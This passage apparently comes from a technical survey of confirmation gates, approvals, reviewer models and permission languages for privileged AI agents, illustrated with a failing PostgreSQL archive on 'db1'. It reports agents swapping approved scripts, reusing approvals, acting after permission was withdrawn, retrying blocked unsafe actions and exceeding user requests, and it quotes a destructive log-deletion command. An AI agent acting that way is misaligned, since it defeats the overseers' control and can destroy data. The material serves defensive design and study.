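`find /var/lib/postgresql/16/main/pg_wal -type f -mtime +7 -delete`

The command looks like routine housekeeping. If the archive job were working, the command would probably do little harm, because the backup store would already hold copies of the old files. But the archive job is failing, so the command would destroy logs that the backups depend on.

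Going by its published scores, CARE would probably rate the command as safe. CARE classes `find` as a program that only reads, and its special rule for `find` checks for attempts to start another program. The published examples of protected paths do not include PostgreSQL's directory. Unless the command matches one of the 139 patterns, its total score is close to 0 and it runs.

The restart that Policy B also requires gets a higher risk score. `systemctl` belongs to a high-risk class because attackers use it to make their programs start automatically, and it scores 0.80 for meaning. The total for `systemctl restart postgresql` is therefore at least 0.24, which is in the warning band. The rule about strong evidence then denies the command without consulting the language model. With its default settings, CARE would probably allow the part of Policy B that damages the backups but refuse the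 restart, which briefly interrupts the database. An owner would have to adjust the scores before using CARE on an administrative agent.

Jing's gate would receive the deletion as a verb and a set of files. If the owner had placed `pg_wal` in a protected zone, the gate would block the deletion even if the archive was healthy. If the agent were allowed to write there, the gate would probably require approval because the action affects many files. This is better than allowing the command, but the approver would still have to check elsewhere whether the archive was healthy.

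Reading the command better cannot solve this, because the text is the same whether or not the archive is working. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) prove this in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. If a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, a check that reads only the text must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random also gives one correct answer out of two on average.

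They tested this with commands for industrial machines, such as setting a machine's speed while a safety beam is clear or blocked. They built 15 pairs, each with the same command in a safe and an unsafe state, and gave them to four small language models. A pair counted only if the model answered both halves correctly. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the halves apart, even with the safety rules in the prompt. With the state added, they got 0, 4, 11 and 13 pairs right. More capable models would probably make better use of the state, but without it they couldn't reliably tell the halves apart either.

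Scores on this test can also be misleading. Given only the text, one model allowed everything and another denied everything. Because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe, the model that denied everything scored 66% and the other scored 34%, though neither could tell a safe state from an unsafe one.

Policy C already contains the missing condition for db1, since it protects unarchived logs. To apply it, the check must read the archive's status directly instead of relying on the agent's description. Taukoor and colleagues add that the state must not change between the check and the action in a way that makes the decision wrong. Immediately before deleting each file on db1, the deletion software could confirm that the backup store holds it. The unarchived logs would fail that test and stay on the disk, leaving it 97% full.

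## Confirmation gates and what an approval covers

Scoring a command or working out its real targets produces a judgement, but a confirmation gate has to enforce it. How much the gate protects depends on whether the agent can bypass it and on exactly what each approval permits.

### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a gate for Windows that divides the work between four components:

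- The planner drafts an action.
- The gate checks the draft against 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny".
- The executor runs only what the gate allowed or someone approved, and checks the approval again just before running it.
- The auditor reads the log of these steps on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

This is separation of duties, a principle from accounting under which the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. It fails if an agent can send its request to another agent that will approve it. It also fails if the agent can alter the gate, so Jing keeps the gate, its rules and the log where the agent cannot write. An agent with root rights on db1 could edit or stop any gate running there, so the executor should hold the root rights, and the model should run under an ordinary account or on another machine.

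Passwords and access tokens need the same treatment. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that the developer who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the login used to merge it. If an agent holds that login, it can merge the change without approval. In their design, only the executing component holds the credential, and it acts only with a valid approval record. PocketOS had no such protection, because its agent could read a token that Railway accepted without approval.

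The three verdicts are common, but Microsoft's agent control specification uses "allow", "warn", "deny" and "escalate" instead. If several policies apply to an action, a combining rule first merges their verdicts. In Jing's system, "deny" stands unless someone explicitly overrides it, and "ask" holds the action for a person. If nobody answers within a fixed time, the gate records a refusal.

Silence must count as refusal because engineers may not be watching when a request arrives. If it counted as consent, the riskiest proposals would run at night or during a busy incident, when engineers are least likely to read them. Refusing can also cause harm, since the disk on db1 may fill while a request waits. But a full disk stops the database without losing committed transactions, and the agent can resubmit its request, whereas nobody can recover a deleted log file that has no other copy.

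If a gate breaks and cannot decide, it should block the action, which engineers call failing closed. Jing tested this with 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file or an unwritable log, and the system failed closed in 87.5% of them.

### Why an approval covers exact bytes and works once

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most agent products ask for approval of each command or call, but some let the user approve a plan, a whole session or every future use of a command. Broad approvals reduce approval fatigue, people's tendency to stop reading frequent requests, but they cover commands that nobody has seen.

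Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a strict test under which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They compare this test with European rules for online payments, which tie each approval code to the amount and the payee, so the code becomes invalid if either changes.

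Jing's first version failed this test because it tied an approval to the description of an action and did not check the contents of the file that would run. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and run the new version. Jing tried seven variants of this swap with a decoy file, and two of them deleted the decoy.

The repair uses a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The gate records the digest when it evaluates the script, and both the gate and the executor compute it again before the script runs. After this change, none of the seven variants ran. Jing also tested a wider set of 31 cases, in which an agent altered an action after approval or forged, reused or misapplied an approval. Adding the executor's check raised the number of cases blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

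An approval must also expire after one use, because it reflects a judgement about one moment. An engineer who approves a restart of db1 has not agreed to a restart every ten minutes. One of Jing's early versions blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Once the executor recorded each approval as used, it blocked them all.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that giving each approval a unique number does not prevent it from being used twice, because two executors could receive the same number at the same moment and both accept it. They distinguish the decision to allow an action from the execution grant, which carries the authority to perform it. A grant starts as "issued" and can change only once, to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". All executors must consult the same record of the grant's state, and the final check, the change to "consumed"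 and the action itself must happen as one indivisible step.

In each of 100 test runs, 32 simultaneous attempts were made to use a single grant, and exactly one succeeded. The test covered a simulated payment and kept its records in memory. Infrastructure changes were left to future work. They will be harder, because restarting a server cannot be part of a database transaction. An executor on db1 would have to mark the approval as used before starting the restart. If it crashed in between, the approval would be used up without a restart, which is safer than restarting the server twice.

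Many current tools fall short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks in which developers build agents. They could check eight approval mechanisms to see whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on the same approval.

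*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports similar faults in 17 published security advisories for the coding tool Cursor and the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product ran something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. The vendors have fixed all of these faults.

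A log entry cannot take the place of a precise approval. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, an entry stating that Alice approved something does not identify the file she saw or the policy in force at the time. Their executing component checks four conditions before it acts:

- The steps that led to the action included the required approval.
- The policy version and the approval records are the ones fixed at the start.
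- The item is identical to the one the reviewer approved.
- Any reused or automatic decision fits the present case.

A test that replayed 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions showed that software can build and check such approval records. The test did not compare the design with a working approval system.

### Results of the 313-case study

Jing's Windows study measured how much each part of the architecture adds. It used 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations disguised to get past a gate, the 31 cases of tampering with approvals and the 32 faults. Five of the disguised commands could not have run on any system, so the attack figures use the other 117.

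The scoring assumes that the agent approves its own requests, so an "ask" verdict counts as if the action had run. Jing chose this as the cautious assumption for an agent working alone.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Text-matching gate | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
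| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture with file-content check | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same with a sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

Another version accepted only typed actions, not shell text. It let through 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of the 117 attacks could be written as typed actions, so the figure is not comparable with the others.

The complete system stopped 106 attacks that succeeded under direct execution. The text-matching gate accounts for 64 of these, the rest of the architecture for 15 and the sandbox for 27. The sandbox therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total, and it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had passed everything else. These shares depend on the order in which Jing added the parts, because each part is credited only with attacks that the earlier ones missed.

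The 23.0% of openly dangerous operations counted as getting through may include some that the gate would have held for a person to review, because the scoring treats held operations as executed.

The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, in a copy of the installation. Of the 66 runs that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of the five was among the commands the model had predicted would succeed. One of them deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area without producing an error. The model had wrongly assumed that a sandbox that refuses to write a file also refuses to delete it.

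Jing then compared the results of 88 commands with the sandbox on and off. Switching it off changed 45 results (51.1%) from refused to executed, and none in the other direction. It also disabled a final approval step, which may explain a few of the 45. During a first attempt at the run without a sandbox, two commands reached the working installation instead of staying within the copy, and a protected file there was lost until Jing restored it.

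The gate refused none of the 54 legitimate tasks. The sandbox, which allowed writing in a smaller area than the gate did, wrongly denied six, so some tasks failed after the gate had approved them. Jing's first count was 11 refusals, but five of those tasks only read files, and the real sandbox would have allowed them. With so few tasks, the true rate of false denials for similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. An owner could probably avoid most of these denials by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted locations.

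The log recorded every step when the system handled one case at a time, but it lost records when several processes wrote to it at once: 9.66% with two processes, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The executor uses this log to check whether an approval has already been used, so a missing record could make a used approval valid again. Jing solved the problem by letting only one process write at a time, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

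Tests exposed the lost records, the swapped scripts and the reusable approvals, all of which design reviews had missed. The tests also exposed a programming error that made the gate refuse certain typed actions every time. That error had made the system look stricter, and therefore safer, in the overall figures.

Jing, the only author, wrote both the system and its test cases on one Windows computer, so another team's benchmark could produce quite different rates. The comparisons between versions are more dependable than the rates because the attack figures all use the same 117 commands, and every version in the table except direct execution and the text-matching gate accepted the same kinds of input. The results for tampering and for the sandbox each come from adding a single part.

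### Telling the model to ask first

A much simpler safeguard is to instruct the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked each to decide what to do in 150 of the cases, five times per case. Together, the three models let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

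These figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. A model that replied "ask" had done what the instruction required, but Jing counted the operation as executed. The figures therefore estimate what would happen if the agent answered yes to its own question, not how often the models ignored the instruction.

GPT-6 Astra never refused, so it scored 100% on both kinds of dangerous operation, even though it answered "ask" in 32.7% of its roughly 750 replies, or about 245 times. Only 150 replies concerned openly dangerous operations, so it could have asked for approval every time and still scored 100% on them. Another 295 concerned disguised operations. Even if every "ask" fell within these two groups, the model must have decided to execute without asking in at least about 200 of the 445 replies (45%). The instruction clearly failed in many cases, but the headline rates exaggerate the failure for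 any system that has a person answer approval requests and treats no answer as a refusal.

The models were inconsistent regardless of how "ask" is scored, unlike a gate with fixed rules, which gives the same verdict every time. Even at the setting meant to minimise random variation, the models gave the same decision in all five attempts for only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

Jing also compares the models with the full system. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and failed to carry out one of 30 legitimate tasks. The full system let through 9 of 117 attacks and refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. The samples differ in size and content, and Jing took a majority vote over five answers for the models but a single verdict for the system. These differences can't easily explain such a large gap in attacks let through, but the gap in refused tasks is much less certain.

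### When the system changes after approval

Even with an exact, single-use approval, an action can become unsafe before it runs. For example, an engineer may approve an action at 14:00, and a colleague may change the system before the executor runs the action at 14:08. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Models rarely catch such changes by themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with an instruction to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each run, the test software withdrew the approval or changed a condition. When it did so silently, every model completed most of its tasks without authority. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, these numbers fell to one and zero. The models had no way to see some of the silent changes, but they also missed many that their tools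 could have shown them.

Checking permission at the moment of action worked better. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. All 12 attempts went through when the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, but none went through when it also checked the permission.

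The check must treat an approval and its conditions as one unit. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket with two approvals. One covers version 7 of the ticket and is still valid. The other covers version 8, the current version, but its owner has withdrawn it. Software that looks separately for a valid approval and for a current version will find both, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

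It is harder to decide which changes should cancel an approval. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, an approval becomes unusable if it expires or if the action, the policy version, the evidence or the recorded context changes. This is safe but can be impractical. If the recorded context for db1 included the exact amount of free disk space, every approval would be cancelled within seconds.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a PostgreSQL database with 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Just before each write, a second program made a change that was either harmless, such as adding an audit note, or serious, such as withdrawing permission. The study compared three checks built into the write itself. The first blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, and the second blocked it if the record concerned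 had changed. The third tested only the stated conditions for the action, for example that a job had failed and that policy allowed a restart.

| What the check compares | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Operations completed safely | Undeclared hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 100% | 29.0% | 2 of 5 |
| The record concerned | 80% | 38.1% | 2 of 5 |
| The stated conditions | 0% | 74.4% | 5 of 5 |

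None of the three checks let through an unsafe write when the stated conditions covered the danger. The last column shows the results for the five hazards that the conditions did not cover. In one of them, an approval expired after the agent read it. The stated conditions required an approval but did not mention its expiry date, so the check on conditions let the action through. The two broader checks stopped it because the record had changed.

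A check that runs as a separate step before a write leaves a gap in which conditions can change. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into this gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, because the gap was very short. If an approval takes eight minutes, the gap is much longer unless the executor checks again at the end of the wait.

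The executor also needs its own record of what the agent saw. In one variant of the test, the model supplied the version number for the comparison, and 4.9% of writes were unsafe because models sometimes gave a number they had not been shown. Using the number recorded by the surrounding software reduced the rate to zero.

A blocked agent may try again. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed, and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents retried an unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When they told agents which condition had failed and showed them its current value, the rate was 1.6%. The test used small open models, and larger models may respond differently, but making a refusal specific takes almost no effort.

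### One approval for db1

Suppose the archive job on db1 is failing because its script still uses the backup store's old address. The agent writes a corrected script and proposes to install it. A working script would let PostgreSQL archive the waiting logs and free the disk. But if the new script reported success without copying anything, PostgreSQL would remove the logs that Policy C protects.

1. **Proposal.** The agent, which has no root rights of its own in this design, submits the new script and a typed action to replace the archive script on db1.
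2. **Gate.** The gate stores the script where the agent cannot change it and computes its digest. It returns "ask" because the action affects backups. The request lists two conditions: db1 is still the live server, and the installed script is still the one the agent read. It expires after 15 minutes.
3. **Approval.** An engineer reads the script itself, without relying on the agent's summary, and approves it. If nobody had answered, the gate would have refused the request and alerted the engineer on call.
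4. **Execution.** Eight minutes later, the executor computes the digest again and checks both conditions. If a colleague has meanwhile moved the live database to db2, the executor refuses and tells the agent which condition failed. Otherwise it marks the approval as used and installs the script with root rights.
5. **Audit.** The auditor looks for a proposal, an approval and a result that belong together. If the approval is marked as used but the log holds no result, the executor may have stopped halfway, and someone has to inspect db1 before approving another attempt.

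The approval protects only against changes described in the request. For example, the backup store may have too little room for nine days of logs. Neither condition covers this, so the executor would install the script, and copying would fail again once the store was full. PostgreSQL would keep the remaining logs, as it does now, and the disk on db1 would continue to fill.

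## People and models as approvers

The engineer in the db1 example read the whole script before approving it, but many requests get less attention. When a gate returns "ask", its protection depends on whether the person or model that answers can recognise a bad action.

### How often people approve

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

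Anthropic tested people's attention to approval requests with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They had no systems of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for a live database might do better. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing approval requests with a model.

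Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The approval rate was 88.2% for a phone call to the airport, 35.3% for permanently deleting an old work file and 20.6% for a public post about the user's trip. Some of these actions did little harm, so approving them was not always a serious mistake.

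For a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. They saw fewer requests but still approved the excessive actions 46.1% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that those rules referred back to them. Fewer requests did not make people stricter in this study, although a session of 18 actions is too short to show the fatigue that builds up over weeks.

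For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. While 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, and 56.1% said they would never grant root access. Requests from an administrative agent may therefore get more attention than ordinary coding requests, at least at first.

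Reviewers of agent-written code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the approval rate for code from GitHub's Copilot agent rose by 9.1 percentage points as reviewers repeated the task. People who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards most of them, so improvement in one agent's code probably doesn't fully explain the rise. None of these studies tested on-call engineers during an outage. These engineers know their systems better than Yan's participants knew the simulated assistant, but they may be tired and under pressure to restore service.

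### What a request has to show

A careful user can still approve a harmful command if the request does not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

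On db1, the poorest request for the clean-up in Policy B would contain only the command:

`find /var/lib/postgresql/16/main/pg_wal -type f -mtime +7 -delete`

An engineer who knows that the disk is 97% full might well approve the command. A better request for it would answer four questions. The file count and the time in this example are illustrative.

| Question | Answer in the request |
|---|---|
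| What does the command affect? | 400 write-ahead log files (6.4 GB) on db1, the live server |
| What will change? | The only copies will disappear, because the archive job has been failing for nine days |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, and existing backups could no longer be brought up to date |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The gate refuses; the disk fills in about five hours and the database stops, without losing committed transactions |

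The last answer gives the engineer a deadline and a reason to repair the archive job instead. Software should work out all four answers from the resolved command and the server's state, because an agent that has misunderstood the problem will also describe it wrongly.

Products only partly meet this standard. The sample request from Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent, in Microsoft's *Run modes* includes the application to restart, the reason (high memory use) and the expected downtime (30 to 60 seconds), but not what happens if nobody answers. AWS states that its operations agent shows the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps.

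There is little evidence yet on how far decisions improve when approval requests are better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests only as a hypothesis that people review an action more closely when they can preview its effects, and less closely as the number of requests grows. Yan's participants approved two-fifths of the excessive actions even though they already had plain descriptions, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Those descriptions did not point out that the user had never asked for the action, which a request could do.

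Salerno and colleagues recommend letting approvers refuse either a single action or a whole approach. An engineer who rejects the `find` command on db1 wants to stop the agent from deleting the same logs with another command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products that let users edit a command before approving it or attach comments to their decision. A comment would let the engineer explain that the logs should not be deleted by any command.

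### When current products ask

The approval settings of current products differ mainly in which actions can run without an approval request. The table's entries for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rely on the *Reframing* survey and Anthropic's description of its tests. The other entries come from the vendors' own pages.

| Product | What runs unasked | What needs approval | How users avoid requests |
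|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Reading and searching files | Commands and file changes | "Don't ask again" rules, or another mode |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Edits inside the project, and actions a classifier allows | Further work after repeated blocks | Bypass mode |
| Codex | Actions inside its sandbox | Actions that cross the sandbox boundary | Full Access mode |
| Azure SRE Agent | Read commands, emails and messages | Changes to Azure resources, in Review mode | Autonomous mode |
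| AWS Ops Agent | Read-only actions | Every change | AWS requires approval for every change |

Claude Code users switch permission modes by pressing Shift+Tab. Anthropic's *Permission modes* notes that moving to auto mode needs no confirmation. Shift+Tab reaches bypass mode, which skips permission requests altogether, only if the user started the program with an option such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Despite its name, accept-edits mode also approves some commands automatically, and Anthropic lists `rm` and `mv` among them.

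Many users had already turned off much of the checking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many standing rules allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run any command. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is active. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.

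An owner who accepts every default in Azure SRE Agent may have an agent that repairs production systems without asking. The agent starts in Review mode, but that setting applies only where an incident response plan or scheduled task has none of its own, and each plan and task defaults to Autonomous. On the page that describes these defaults, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Administrators can also write a hook, a script that evaluates individual calls. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, a hook's "allow" skips all later checks.

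Microsoft advises owners to watch the agent for two to four weeks and then stop requiring approval for the actions they consistently approve. Consistent approval is weak evidence that an action is safe, because tired reviewers also approve consistently. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Checking how the approved actions turned out would be a better test.

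AWS Ops Agent, until recently called AWS DevOps Agent, became able to make changes on request in August 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, this ability is off by default, and the log links each approval to the person who gave it. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a trial in which the agent was asked to carry out two repairs. It added a missing network route after Takayama approved the request, but it could not restore a database's missing firewall rule because that operation was not on AWS's supported list.

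AWS's guide, which Takayama quotes, limits the damage a careless approval can do. The agent receives temporary credentials for only the approved operation and resources, and it refuses to delete resources even if an operator has approved the deletion. Approvals can still vary in scope. AWS's *ApprovalAction* ties each decision to one paused call, but its example button labels include "Approve Broader" alongside "Approve Exact".

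### Two reviewing models in SHIELDS

A second model can answer the request in place of a person. Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*, describe a system that corrects insecure settings on Linux machines. A scanner first compares a machine with a security standard from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. Each failed rule, or finding, then goes through these steps:

1. A triage agent sets aside findings that are too risky to automate. A fixed filter has already removed those about disk partitions and file systems, where a mistake could lose data or leave the machine unable to start.
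2. A remedy agent proposes a fix.
3. A review agent judges the quality of the fix, and a quality agent judges its effect on the rest of the system, such as interrupted services.
4. If both approve, the remedy agent carries out the fix and the scanner checks the rule again. After a rejection or a failed scan, the remedy agent tries again, up to three times in total.

The best of six models, gpt-oss-120b, fixed 110 of 150 findings (73.3%) on the largest test machine. On the smallest, which had 11 to 18 findings, the models fixed 7.7% to 36.4%. These figures do not measure the quality of the reviews. Hamara and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers rejected a fix or whether any fix caused damage, and they did not run a version without reviewers.

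The published prompts also describe a weaker gate than the design does. The review agent reads the remedy agent's description of its plan, but the prompts do not tie the approval to the commands that follow. The quality agent's prompt describes a health check after the fix, when any harm has already happened. If the review agent rejects the remedy agent's plan three times, the prompts instruct the remedy agent to go ahead with its best plan. By contrast, Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and the process ends if no user is present.

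### Error rates of approval classifiers

Auto mode sends commands and other potentially harmful actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second reviews only the actions the first flags, and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

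| Version | Real actions wrongly blocked | Excessive actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false denials but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for excessive actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

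The classifier did far better than people in the test with 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. If the classifier had instead passed its 937 suspicious commands to the testers, and they had answered as before, they would have blocked 137. People would probably pay more attention to rare requests with clear warnings, but the results from Yan's second group suggest that they would still approve many of them.

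Results on administrative work are less encouraging. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous permission scenarios from software operations, in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81%. Many of the risky changes were edits to files inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check by design. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them through version control, but if the folder holds a live server's configuration, an edit can take effect before anyone reviews it.

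Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. After a year of running Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft also believes that people should review irreversible actions.

### Shared blind spots and separate information

A reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In SHIELDS, one model plays all four roles, so an error about Linux that produces a bad fix could also lead the reviewer to approve it. Liu and colleagues suspected the same of the judge in CARE. Hamara and colleagues suggest stronger models for the reviewing roles but have not tested them, so their results do not show how much a different reviewer would help.

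Giving the reviewer different information from the agent can help even if the two models are closely related. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family as the agents it checked. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action and instructions planted in a log do not reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on the excessive actions. It missed the fewest of these when it saw only the proposed actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

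Giving the classifier more context also helped. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial scenarios, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

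In another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks hidden in material the agent reads, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so there was little left for the reviewer to block. The test is more informative about Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

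More information does not help a model that lacks the knowledge to interpret it. If both models believe that `pg_wal` holds disposable logs, a list of its files will not correct them. Withholding tool output can also hide relevant facts from a classifier. If it sees only the user's request to free disk space on db1 and the agent's `find` command, it cannot know that the archive job is failing unless the gate supplies the archive's status.

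## Languages for permissions and recovery strategies

Deleting old logs on db1 is harmless while the archive job is working but destructive while it is failing. An engineer who has to remember this for every request will eventually forget. If the condition is written down once as a rule, software can apply it every time.

Such rules are either permission rules, which define what an agent may do, or recovery strategies, which define what should happen when something fails. Policy C is a permission rule because it stops a deletion but never frees any disk space, whereas Policies A and B start actions of their own. A permission rule only has to determine whether one proposed action may run, but a recovery strategy has to cover several actions, the waits between them and when to give up.

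### Trigger, condition and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action or a change in the agent's surroundings. If every condition holds when it occurs, the response follows. In this language, Policy C might look like this:

```
rule @protect_logs
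trigger Shell
check
    deletes_log_file
    !archive_holds_file
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A rule can end the task with `stop`, prompt the user, run a predefined action or make the model re-examine its plan. The conditions are ordinary program functions, so this rule works only if someone writes an `archive_holds_file` function that actually checks the backup store.

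The team gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts only if two categories are excluded in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The team inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. The rules were not tested on deleting sensitive files, the category closest to an administrator's work, because the agent refused all 30 of those instructions. The team wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the rules would probably catch less in real use.

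The checks cost almost nothing. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent's average run took 25.4 seconds.

### Permit and forbid

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, handles permissions as requests. Each request names who is asking, the action and the resource. These two rules let an agent delete files, except for logs that the archive does not hold:

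```
permit (principal == Agent::"ops",
        action == Action::"deleteFile", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteFile", resource)
when   { resource.isLog }
unless { resource.archived };
```

Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. It evaluates each request using the data it receives, so other software must supply the current value of `archived`.

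*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of rule, the requirement, and a safeguard against missing facts. The system allows an action only if at least one permit applies, no prohibition applies, every relevant requirement holds and every check has run. For example, the agent could not delete the log if the backup store did not respond.

The system was tested on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Without it, small Qwen models carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbade, and with it they carried out none. The share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%, when the agent received an explanation for each refusal.

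Refusing by default blocks legitimate work when the permits are too narrow. In a second test, agents could read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. An administrative agent with such a policy could diagnose a fault in db1 but not repair it.

### Rules inside the kernel

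A check on the agent's tool calls can miss what happens inside a script. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, therefore enforce rules in the Linux kernel, using eBPF, a way to run small programs there. The rules cover every process the agent starts:

```
source AGENT = exec "ops-agent"
rule keep-logs:
  block unlink "/var/lib/postgresql/16/main/pg_wal/**" if AGENT
  because "These logs may have no other copy."
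```

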